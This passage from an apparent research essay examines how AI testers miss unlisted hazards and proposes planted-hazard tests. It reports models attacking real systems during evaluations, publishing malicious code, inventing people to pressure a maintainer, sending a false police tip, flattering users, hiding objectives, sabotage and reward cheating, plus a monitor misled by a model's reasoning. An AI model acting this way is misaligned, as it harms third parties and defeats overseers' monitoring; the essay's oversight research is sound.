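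Several testers held back when they wrote as themselves. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that it was easier to treat a third-person character as an experiment. If this reluctance is common, testers may miss some harms because they are too embarrassed to try for them. Writing as an invented character would be an easy remedy, but a study of 11 people is too small to show how much more testers would find.

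### What organizations let testers find

A capable and varied team can still search narrowly if its employer wants it to. Ren and colleagues interviewed practitioners in China, who described several ways this happens.

Focusing on compliance can narrow what red-teamers look for. An outside expert who tested a government system received a list of four to five thousand restricted terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A team can work through such a list for weeks without asking what else might go wrong. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, so that regulators would pursue another company instead, a goal that leaves little reason to look for harms no regulator has named.

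In eleven of the interviews, red-teaming began only after developers had built the product, and in four it came just before release. By then, a finding that calls for a redesign is expensive to act on, and managers may not want to hear it. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found that it could pause the sensors that fed an AI weather forecasting system, and its leaders angrily ordered it to stop. Readers of the final report can't tell whether testers missed a hazard or recognized it and then dropped it.

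Staffing adds to the pressure. One government project had six junior red-teamers and seventeen senior engineers. A junior tester in that position needs some confidence to report a harm that has no category, because they must persuade the engineers both that the behaviour occurred and that it counts as harmful.

Knowing a model's defences can also narrow what red-teamers look for. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. This resembles the chess players whose eyes kept returning to the familiar checkmate. However, the researcher's account is one person's impression, and knowing a system well can also help a tester notice that something has changed.

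Some teams had widened their own definitions. A product manager for an educational system for schoolchildren said the team usually called misleading content "not good" rather than "harmful", but tested for it anyway. Borderline cases are easier to report under a looser category like this than on a form that accepts only "harmful" or "safe".

All of this evidence comes from interviews in which practitioners described pressures they feel, and the researchers found some of the interviewees through earlier ones. To learn how many hazards red-teamers miss because of these pressures, someone would need to have similar teams test the same system under different management, which no one has done.

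### Discovery by people and by automated search

The case for human testers rests largely on things they noticed without being asked to. OpenAI's red-teamers heard GPT-4o imitate their voices, and Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks by chance. Ganguli and colleagues note that specialists who tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, reported problems with copyright and trademarks, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had not raised. Expertise may not be the whole reason, since these problems are more of a concern with an image generator than with a chatbot. Microsoft also expects testers to find harms beyond the list they are given.

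These accounts show that people find unlisted harms, but they don't give a hit rate because companies have no count of the harms the same testers missed. Walter also quotes a 2025 document in which Microsoft observes that testers tend to leave "less obvious categories underexplored".

Automated search can try far more possibilities than people can. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic's fellowship programme that searches for categories of ordinary questions that a model answers badly. One such category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

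The search works in a loop. One model proposes a category, and another writes realistic questions in that category. The system under test answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a written principle, such as "The assistant should not be racist." A filter marks down questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, since a bad answer to those is no surprise. The search combines the answers' scores into a score for the category, which it uses to decide what to try next.

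Rahn and colleagues applied two versions of this search to seven models, with 12 principles. Both found worse categories than random sampling with the same number of questions. One model suggested "Wine and Whine: Advanced Venting Techniques" when asked for funny names for university courses for women. Another was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A human red-teamer would have little reason to try that combination.

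The method is therefore good at finding unexpected triggers, which people are bad at, but the harms still have to fall under the 12 principles. If a model gave reckless financial advice to anyone who wrote in a hurry, and no principle covered such advice, the answers would get a low score and the search would move on to other categories.

A person reading the results might notice an unlisted harm, but would mostly see categories that had scored high on listed harms. A random sample of conversations doesn't have this bias, but rare failures are just as rare in the sample, which is the problem that led the researchers to build the search. The low prevalence of these failures would make them harder for readers to catch.

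## What AI testers failed to notice and how it came to light

Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published accounts of harmful behaviour that their staff overlooked during testing or found only later. These accounts describe professional AI testing, which the construction and baggage studies don't, though they aren't experiments on hazard recognition. The failures happened at different points. In some cases nobody had read the relevant log. In another, testers sensed a problem before the release, but the company went ahead with it.

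### Excessive flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. The model praised an absurd business idea and said it was proud of someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

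*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI checked the update before release. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests dealt mostly with harm malicious users could cause. A few users tried the new version, and experienced staff chatted with it to judge whether it seemed helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for it.

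Some of those testers still said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. The test scores were good and the trial users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

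The testers noticed a difference but didn't identify it as sycophancy. Their instructions left sycophancy out, but they probably knew the concept, because the Model Spec already discouraged it and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. That makes it a borderline example of an untrained hazard. If the testers had called the model "sycophantic" instead of "slightly off", the decision might have been different, because they would have been describing a breach of a written rule.

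The people who approved the release made a different mistake. They knew about the testers' concern but decided it did not outweigh the numbers. In signal detection terms, their response criterion was too strict for this case, and OpenAI has since called the decision wrong. Whether a looser criterion would work better in general depends on how often testers feel the same way about harmless updates, because it would block many of those too. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not report how many of the others drew similar remarks.

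In response to both failures, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which should help with sycophancy but not with the next hazard it has no test for. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. This could help with hazards nobody has named, if managers keep the promise when user trials look good. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

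### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic measures how well its Claude models can hack by giving them "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Staff were not checking whether the model had attacked a real target, because the exercises were supposed to have no connection to the internet.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own logs two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Within a day, staff found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized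 access to a real organization's systems.

In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. All six runs used test environments from an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

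The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the environments were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic something specific to search for, and the search took only a day, so the incidents can't have been very hard to recognize once someone looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the delay. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the logs afterwards.

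Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, because even reviewers who are better trained to recognize hazards can't spot one in a log they never receive. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them slightly more than half the time.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete because it missed a set of logs from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The logs recorded a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The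 scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### A second reading of the same logs

Anthropic's staff also changed their minds about what the logs contained. On July 30, six days after finding the first three incidents, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' conduct. The company argued that the models had been told everything around them was simulated and had attacked real systems believing this.

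By August 31, Anthropic no longer considered the problem purely operational. On September 9, it said its earlier claims about what the models believed had been too strong. It now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

The revision is based mainly on experiments with the log from Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Researchers restarted it from various points in the log and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding history,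 were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

This case is better evidence about recognition than the months of silence are. The staff had the right logs, knew that each contained a break-in, and still identified only part of what was wrong. The environment really was misconfigured, and they may have stopped looking once they had that explanation, much as the chess players settled for a familiar checkmate. But Anthropic attributes the oversight to its hurry to disclose the incidents. The hazard was also not entirely new to the company, which had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models.

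An AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness also had trouble with the same log. In a test, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. Because of the reasoning, the monitor had concluded that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic did not run this comparison on people, who might be harder to persuade, but its own first explanation also relied on what the models said they believed.

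Tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise.

### Discovery through network traffic

AISI noticed a similar problem within days. In late July 2026 it was comparing seven models on two simulated networks, again to measure hacking ability, and had deliberately given them internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems on the morning of July 28. The evaluation team started reading the agent's log within minutes and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

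The misconduct had begun on July 25. Staff later reviewed all 122 runs, with automated scans and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. One agent had invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

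AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. The alert came from a general system that reacted to unusual traffic, whatever its cause. This fits the earlier suggestion that knowing what is normal helps to reveal hazards nobody has listed. However, the alert led staff to only one run, and finding the others took a deliberate search of the rest.

People outside AISI also recognized the danger. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's evaluators had not anticipated an attack on real people, but the hazard was familiar to the maintainer, since anyone who reviews code from strangers has reason to expect malicious submissions.

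### Delays in noticing and in reporting

The time between an incident and its disclosure includes the time an organization takes to notice the problem and the time it then takes to tell those affected. Only the time taken to notice is relevant to hazard recognition.

In July 2026, Anthropic was testing whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form and falsely said that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

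Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the local broadcaster 6abc, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, 81 days in total.

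| Incident | Date | Organization noticed | Those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January 2026 | August | by September 9 |
| First three Anthropic break-ins | from April 2026 | July 24 | from July 27 |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | July 25–28, 2026 | July 28 | by August 4 |

In the Anthropic break-ins too, most of the delay came before anyone noticed.

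The police tip also shows how a list of prohibited actions can leave a gap. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had forbidden Claude to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything or make a destructive submission, but had not forbidden it to fill in and send forms. Anyone checking the log against those rules would have had to decide whether a made-up witness statement counted as "destructive".

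Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions on real websites, and judged that they had done minimal harm. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Without knowing when an organization noticed a problem, outsiders can't separate the delay in noticing it from the delay in reporting it. Suppose an agent breaches a data portal in June and the portal's owner first hears of it in September. The agent's developer may have been slow to detect the breach, finding it in September and reporting it at once, or it may have known within a day and kept quiet for months.

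### Why no miss rate follows

All these cases became public because somebody eventually found what had gone wrong. Nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered, so these cases can't establish a miss rate. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins. It would have missed a quarter of them if there were four in total and more than nine-tenths if there were 40, and the published record would be the same in either case.

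The formula that Caseley and colleagues applied to two companies' hazard lists can also give a rough estimate of how many break-ins Anthropic's two searches missed. The first search found three and the second found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean none were missed. But the formula assumes the searches were independent, and Anthropic already knew about all four break-ins when it designed the second search. Both searches also looked for signs of internet access, so they could have missed an agent that did something harmful without going online. The estimate therefore applies at most to incidents like the four already known.

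The number of incidents an organization publishes is a poor measure of how observant its staff are. Anthropic reported its break-ins because it searched for them, while a company that never searched would have nothing to report. The published accounts also come from the organizations whose testing failed, and outsiders can rarely check them. Georgetown Law asked what internal reports of sycophancy OpenAI had received before and after the update. Those reports would help show how many testers were worried and how clearly they said so.

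Most of the cases show little about how people judge what they see, because no person had looked at the evidence. In one exception that Anthropic mentions, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, some of which rewarded models for cheating, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. As in the gorilla experiment with radiologists, looking in the right place was not enough, though the reviewers had more help because a monitor had already pointed to the problem. Anthropic does not report how many flags the reviewers wrongly dismissed or how many they handled correctly, so a miss rate cannot be calculated here either.

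### Problems caught before release

Problems that testers catch in time seldom become incidents, so a collection of incidents makes testers look worse than they are. In one recorded success, Anthropic staff noticed in February 2026 that Mythos Preview, a model they were training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version.

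The notes were odd and someone had to interpret them, but Anthropic was already looking for the underlying hazard. The company had been building tools to detect models that cheat for rewards since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose cheating it had discovered only late in training. The discovery is therefore best counted as a new example of a known hazard.

The voice imitation that OpenAI's red-teamers heard in GPT-4o is a better example of people noticing a problem that wasn't on their list. The staff who tried the April 2025 update are a partial example, because they sensed an unlisted problem before release but could report only a feeling to the people deciding whether to release it.

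## How to train and test AI staff on hazards outside the list

The recorded incidents can't yield a miss rate because nobody knew beforehand which logs contained a hazard, but examiners can measure one by planting hazards themselves. Airports have tested their staff this way for more than twenty years, and researchers at Anthropic have had people look for faults planted in AI models. These methods suggest one design for testing whether AI staff recognize hazards outside their list and another for testing whether training helps. Both are proposals that nobody appears to have tried with AI testers.

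### Planted threats in airport luggage

Threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts. The idea is older than airport scanners. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied threat image projection at a European airport, where the system altered about 3 in every 100 bag images. The computer picks a bag at random and adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't,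 staff search the bag. When a screener lets a fictional threat through, the system records a miss. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

The planted threats vary in difficulty, so a screener can score badly just by getting the hard ones. To find out how many it takes for this luck to even out, Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners had seen over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The results fitted the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

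new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test, and k is the length of the new test divided by the length of the old one.

| Reliability | Planted threats needed per screener, average | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (enough to compare groups) | 125 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 (minimum for decisions about a person) | 214 | 159 | 324 |
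| 0.9 (ideal for decisions about a person) | 481 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 planted threats in six months. AI staff would see far fewer, because reading a log takes much longer than looking at a bag. Someone who read ten logs a day, with 3 in every 100 planted, would need more than 400 working days to see 125 planted logs. If AI staff differ from one another about as much as screeners do, a test with 20 planted logs would have a reliability of only about 0.27. Such a test could compare large groups of staff, but it would be too unreliable for deciding who keeps a job.

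A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores on planted threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of them. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item.

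### Weaknesses of the airport method

Some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport and found something artificial or unrealistic in 34% of them. One bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe.

The same researchers later asked 83 other screeners to search these images. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that a threat was easier to find when it lay at an odd angle to the neatly packed things around it. But the researchers estimate that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding bags with little in them made a bigger difference, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.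 A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the usual score is too optimistic.

The supply of images is also limited. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognize the images. As scores bunched near the top, telling good screeners from weaker ones took about twice as many planted threats.

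Planting threats also makes them more common. This is partly the purpose, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, but the score then reflects how well people detect threats when they see one about every thirty bags. Screeners may also get into the habit of assuming a bag is safe when they press the button and learn that it held no fictional threat. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate, because the system counted mistaken alarms together with bags that staff had rightly stopped for breaking other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

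Threat image projection measures how often screeners miss guns, knives and bombs, which are all on their list of things to look for. This is its most important limitation for studying untrained hazards.

### Planted faults in AI models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic, in which investigators looked for a fault in a model without knowing what kind of fault it was. The organizers had trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models make 52 mistakes, such as giving recipes extra credit for containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit the mistakes, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and the organizers also trained it to hide its reason for doing so.

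Four teams then investigated the model. The organizers planned to give them about a day to look for anything concerning, then show them one odd habit, ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and ask for its cause and a list of related behaviours. To pass, a team had to name the cause and more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

| Team | What it could examine | Hours of work before the key discovery | Result |
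|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its internal workings and its training data | 1.5 | Passed |
| 2 | The model, its internal workings and its training data | 31 | Passed |
| 3 | The model and its training data | 10 | Passed |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Over 70 in total | Failed, with under 15% of the behaviours found |

All three successful teams identified the fault by finding the invented documents in the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, which is how most red-teamers work, and it failed. The comparison is weak evidence of how people in general would do, because it covers only four teams of different sizes and backgrounds. But it shows that skilled investigators can spend 70 hours with an unlisted fault and not work out what it is.

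The planted material also contained accidental clues. The program that wrote the invented documents kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza, and one team found a document by searching for that name. Another team benefited from hidden tags that the organizers had failed to remove from 44 of about 70,000 training examples. The fastest investigator gave the model a sentence containing "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase from the game's own instructions, and checked which of the model's internal features became active.

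*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a shorter game with one human auditor, Samuel Bowman, who does similar work before Anthropic releases a model. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and two had not. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman classified all five models correctly within two hours, a result that coin flips would produce once in 32 tries. The agent's reports exposed only one saboteur. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts that the agent had scored as most worrying, because averaging the scores had hidden the evidence in them.

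This is encouraging evidence that a person can add something to an automated search. However, the game tested recognition of a listed hazard, because Bowman knew that any fault would be sabotage. The saboteurs also had not learned to hide their sabotage.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. AI agents investigating the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when they only talked to the model, and in 30.9% when they could also read results from a standard set of test scenarios, which mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage. The scenarios helped them find a model that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but made them worse at finding one with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60).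 Each agent could submit ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so these rates don't measure false alarms.

An examiner could give human testers the AuditBench models, but those models are public, and many professional AI testers may have read about them.

### A test with held-out categories

A test for log readers could have an answer key, as in the airport tests, and keep the hazards secret, as in the Anthropic game. The examiner would first collect all the lists of harms, training slides, guidelines and earlier reports the readers have learned from. Experts would then propose kinds of hazard that appear in none of these and agree on which ones are harmful. The test needs several of these new kinds, because a poor result on one may only show that that hazard is hard to see.

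One category might be agents that treat permission given once as permanent. For example, a user lets the agent open a colleague's calendar to arrange a meeting. Two hundred steps later, the agent opens the calendar again to find out whether the colleague is on holiday. The company and the colleague are invented, so the example doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

The examiner produces the logs by running an agent in a simulated office with no connection to real systems, then editing as few lines as possible. Each hazardous log has a clean version with the same events, except that the colleague has given the agent lasting permission to use the calendar. Each tester reads only one version. Similarly, in their 2025 experiment, Riz à Porta and colleagues used every image with and without its threat, and no screener saw both. If both versions of a log go through the same editing, a clumsy sentence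 or a repeated name can't reveal which one contains the hazard.

Before the test, a few people learn what the held-out category is and then read the logs. If they can't find the hazard in a log, that log is too obscure. If these informed readers find 80% of the hazards and the testers later find 30%, the 50-point gap estimates how much leaving this hazard off the list lowers the detection rate. Another small group, which knows nothing about the hazards, tries to guess which logs someone has edited, and the examiner discards the ones they pick.

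A tester might then get 100 logs: 10 with held-out hazards, 10 with hazards from the usual list, and 80 clean ones, including the twins. The listed hazards help show whether a tester who misses the held-out ones is reading carelessly or has trouble only with unfamiliar kinds.

One log in five would contain a hazard, which is probably far more than in ordinary work, so the test would tend to overstate how much people notice. Lowering the share to the airport's 3% would require nearly 700 logs for the same 20 hazards. An easier check would be to add a few more planted logs to the testers' normal work over the following months and see whether the hit rate drops. The testers should know that this happens occasionally, as airport screeners do, and someone with the answer key must be on hand to stop a planted hazard from triggering a real emergency response.

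Long sessions may also affect the results. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) found that screeners in a laboratory stayed equally good at telling dangerous bags from safe ones for a full hour, though their readiness to report changed. In a four-month study at an airport, hit rates fell with time only when screeners had many images to check per minute. Nobody knows whether log readers can keep up their performance for as long, so each tester should get the logs in a different random order.

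After every log, testers answer the same open question, such as "Describe anything here that could cause harm, and explain why." A form with boxes for particular harms would give the categories away. Testers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The examiner can use these ratings to calculate hit and false alarm rates at several cut-offs, and to estimate how much the evidence varies among hazardous logs and among clean ones. The corrected sensitivity measure d<sub>a</sub> requires that estimate.

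Two people who don't know who wrote an answer score its explanation:

| Score | Example of an answer about the calendar |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a complaint about an unrelated harmless step |
| 1 | Something about the calendar seems odd |
| 2 | The agent opened the calendar a second time without asking |
| 3 | The permission covered one meeting, so the agent had no right to look again, and the colleague's absences may be private |

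The examiner should report both the share of hazards that score at least 1 and the share that score at least 2. A large difference would mean that testers often have a suspicion they can't explain, like the OpenAI staff who thought the April 2025 model felt slightly off. Those testers might need more help describing problems than noticing them.

Reports about clean logs count as false alarms, but experts should read them before scoring because a tester may have found a real hazard that the examiner overlooked. If so, the examiner adds it to the answer key and rescores everyone who read that log.

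Companies could also plant hazards to test the checks they already rely on. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a process for finding faulty training environments. The process caught many faults but missed some, and the company had not quantified how effective it was. Staff could plant 50 known faults among the environments and count how many the process catches.

### Keeping the categories secret

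A held-out category is useful only while the testers don't know about it, so the people who write the test should not train or manage the testers. Marks and colleagues kept the builders of their model behind an information barrier for the same reason. The test logs must also stay out of AI training data, because testers might otherwise get help reading logs from a model that has learned the answers.

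Feedback is harder to handle. Airport screeners learn at once whether they caught a planted threat, which keeps them motivated and helps them improve. But telling a log reader that the second look at the calendar was a hazard trains them on it, so it can no longer test whether they recognize hazards they weren't trained on. Managers will also want to know what their staff missed. One solution is for the examiner to explain half of the hazard categories to everyone after the test and report only an overall hit rate for the rest, which can then be used again.

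The examiner should retire a category once it enters the training, a public incident makes it widely known, or a tester has talked about it. The examiner can also use scores to detect leaks that nobody admits to. Suppose testers find 30% of the hazards in a category at first and 55% a year later. If they still find only 30% in new categories, they have probably become familiar with the old one. If they also do much better on the new ones, they have probably become better at recognizing unfamiliar hazards. Including a few new categories in every round would provide the comparison that the airport researchers lacked.

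When the examiner retires a category from the test, they can ask testers whether they had heard of it before the test and recalculate the score without those who had. The examiner then adds the category to the usual list of harms, so that testers can be trained to look for it.

Writing good categories takes a lot of expert time, so companies might want to share them. Aviation has a precedent in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library*, which lists a common set of fictional threats for British scanners. But if AI companies shared their held-out categories, a leak at one company would spoil the test for all of them.

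### A trial of training

The same kind of test could show whether training on varied hazards helps AI testers recognize new ones, as it seemed to help students who searched X-rays of baggage. The trial would randomly assign testers to practise on one category of hazard, practise on several, or get no hazard training. All three groups would then take a test with the same hazard categories, none of which appeared in the training.

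Suppose there are six categories:

- overstepping a permission
- leaving bad news out of a summary
- posing as another person
- changing shared settings for good
- pressuring someone to agree
- covering up a mistake

The group with varied training practises on the first three categories. Each third of the single-category group practises on a different one of those three, so that the result doesn't depend on a single category. Both trained groups get the same number of practice logs and the same amount of time. The untrained group spends that time proofreading ordinary reports, so that everyone is equally tired when the test begins. The test uses the last three categories.

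Half of the participants in each group instead train on the last three categories and take a test on the first three. Every category is then familiar to some people and new to others, so differences in visibility can't explain the result, although they could for the construction crews. All groups also need identical instructions, because a group told to "report anything unfamiliar" may raise more alarms regardless of what it has learned.

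The test should include new examples of the trained categories. If people can't find those, the training didn't teach them to recognize the trained categories, and a poor score on the held-out categories is not evidence of whether training transfers.

If only the varied training helped, as in the baggage experiments, varied courses would be worth the effort of writing them. If both trained groups did equally well and better than the untrained group, the benefit would probably come from practice at reading logs for hazards, and a course on one category would be enough. If the group with varied training found more hazards but also raised many more false alarms, the researchers would have to compare sensitivity before concluding that it had learned to recognize hazards better. A second test three months later, with fresh categories, would show whether any benefit lasts. If varied training helped,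 a later trial could compare it with a short list of general sources of harm, like the energy prompts in construction.

### How many answers the trial needs

The number of answers depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that one group in the trial has a true hit rate of 18% and another has 57%, the construction crews' figures outside and inside the fatal four. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that isn't there. The number of independent answers needed per group is then

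n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.18 and 0.57 the result is about 23. Comparing all three groups with one another gives chance three opportunities to produce a false result, and a common correction for this raises the number to about 31.

An answer here is one person's response to one planted hazard, and the formula assumes that no answer helps to predict another. Answers from the same person do help. A careful reader who finds one held-out hazard is more likely to find the next, so ten answers from one tester contain less information than single answers from ten testers. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of answers by

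1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per tester and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. This is the effect on the original 23 if each tester reads ten logs with held-out hazards:

| Correlation between one tester's answers | Answers needed per group | Testers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 9 |
| 1 | 230 | 23 |

If the correlation between a tester's results on different hazards is 1, each tester finds all ten hazards or none, so the nine answers after the first add no information. No one knows the correlation for log readers. A small pilot could estimate it, and until then, planning for fewer than about ten testers per group would be unwise.

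A difference of 39 points would also be very large for a training course. To detect a rise in the hit rate from 18% to 30%, the trial would need about 198 independent answers per group. If each tester gave ten answers, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same tester, each group would need 74 testers, more than most companies employ. Several companies could run the trial together, or researchers could recruit people with no testing experience and accept that professionals might respond differently.

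### What a perfect score proves

A tester who reads 20 logs with planted hazards and finds all 20 could still have a miss rate well above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. This chance is about 5% when m is 14%, so the examiner can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is no higher than about 14%.

| Hazards found, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
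|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The top row applies to Bowman, who caught three saboteurs out of three. A tester with that record could still miss more than half of such models. A single miss also makes a big difference. A tester who finds 19 out of 20 could have a miss rate of up to 22%.

Luck strongly affects scores on very short tests. If 30 testers each find 57% of hazards on average and take a five-hazard test, one or two of them will probably get a perfect score. Those testers will probably score closer to 57% on a second test, so a manager has little reason to call them experts on unfamiliar hazards after the first.

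These limits also apply only to hazards like the ones in the test. Finding 20 overstepped permissions in 20 logs is good evidence of skill at spotting overstepped permissions, but little evidence of skill at noticing when an agent leaves bad news out of a summary. Twenty hazards spread over ten categories give better evidence about unfamiliar hazards in general, though that still depends on how the examiner chose the categories.

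### Estimating what two teams both missed

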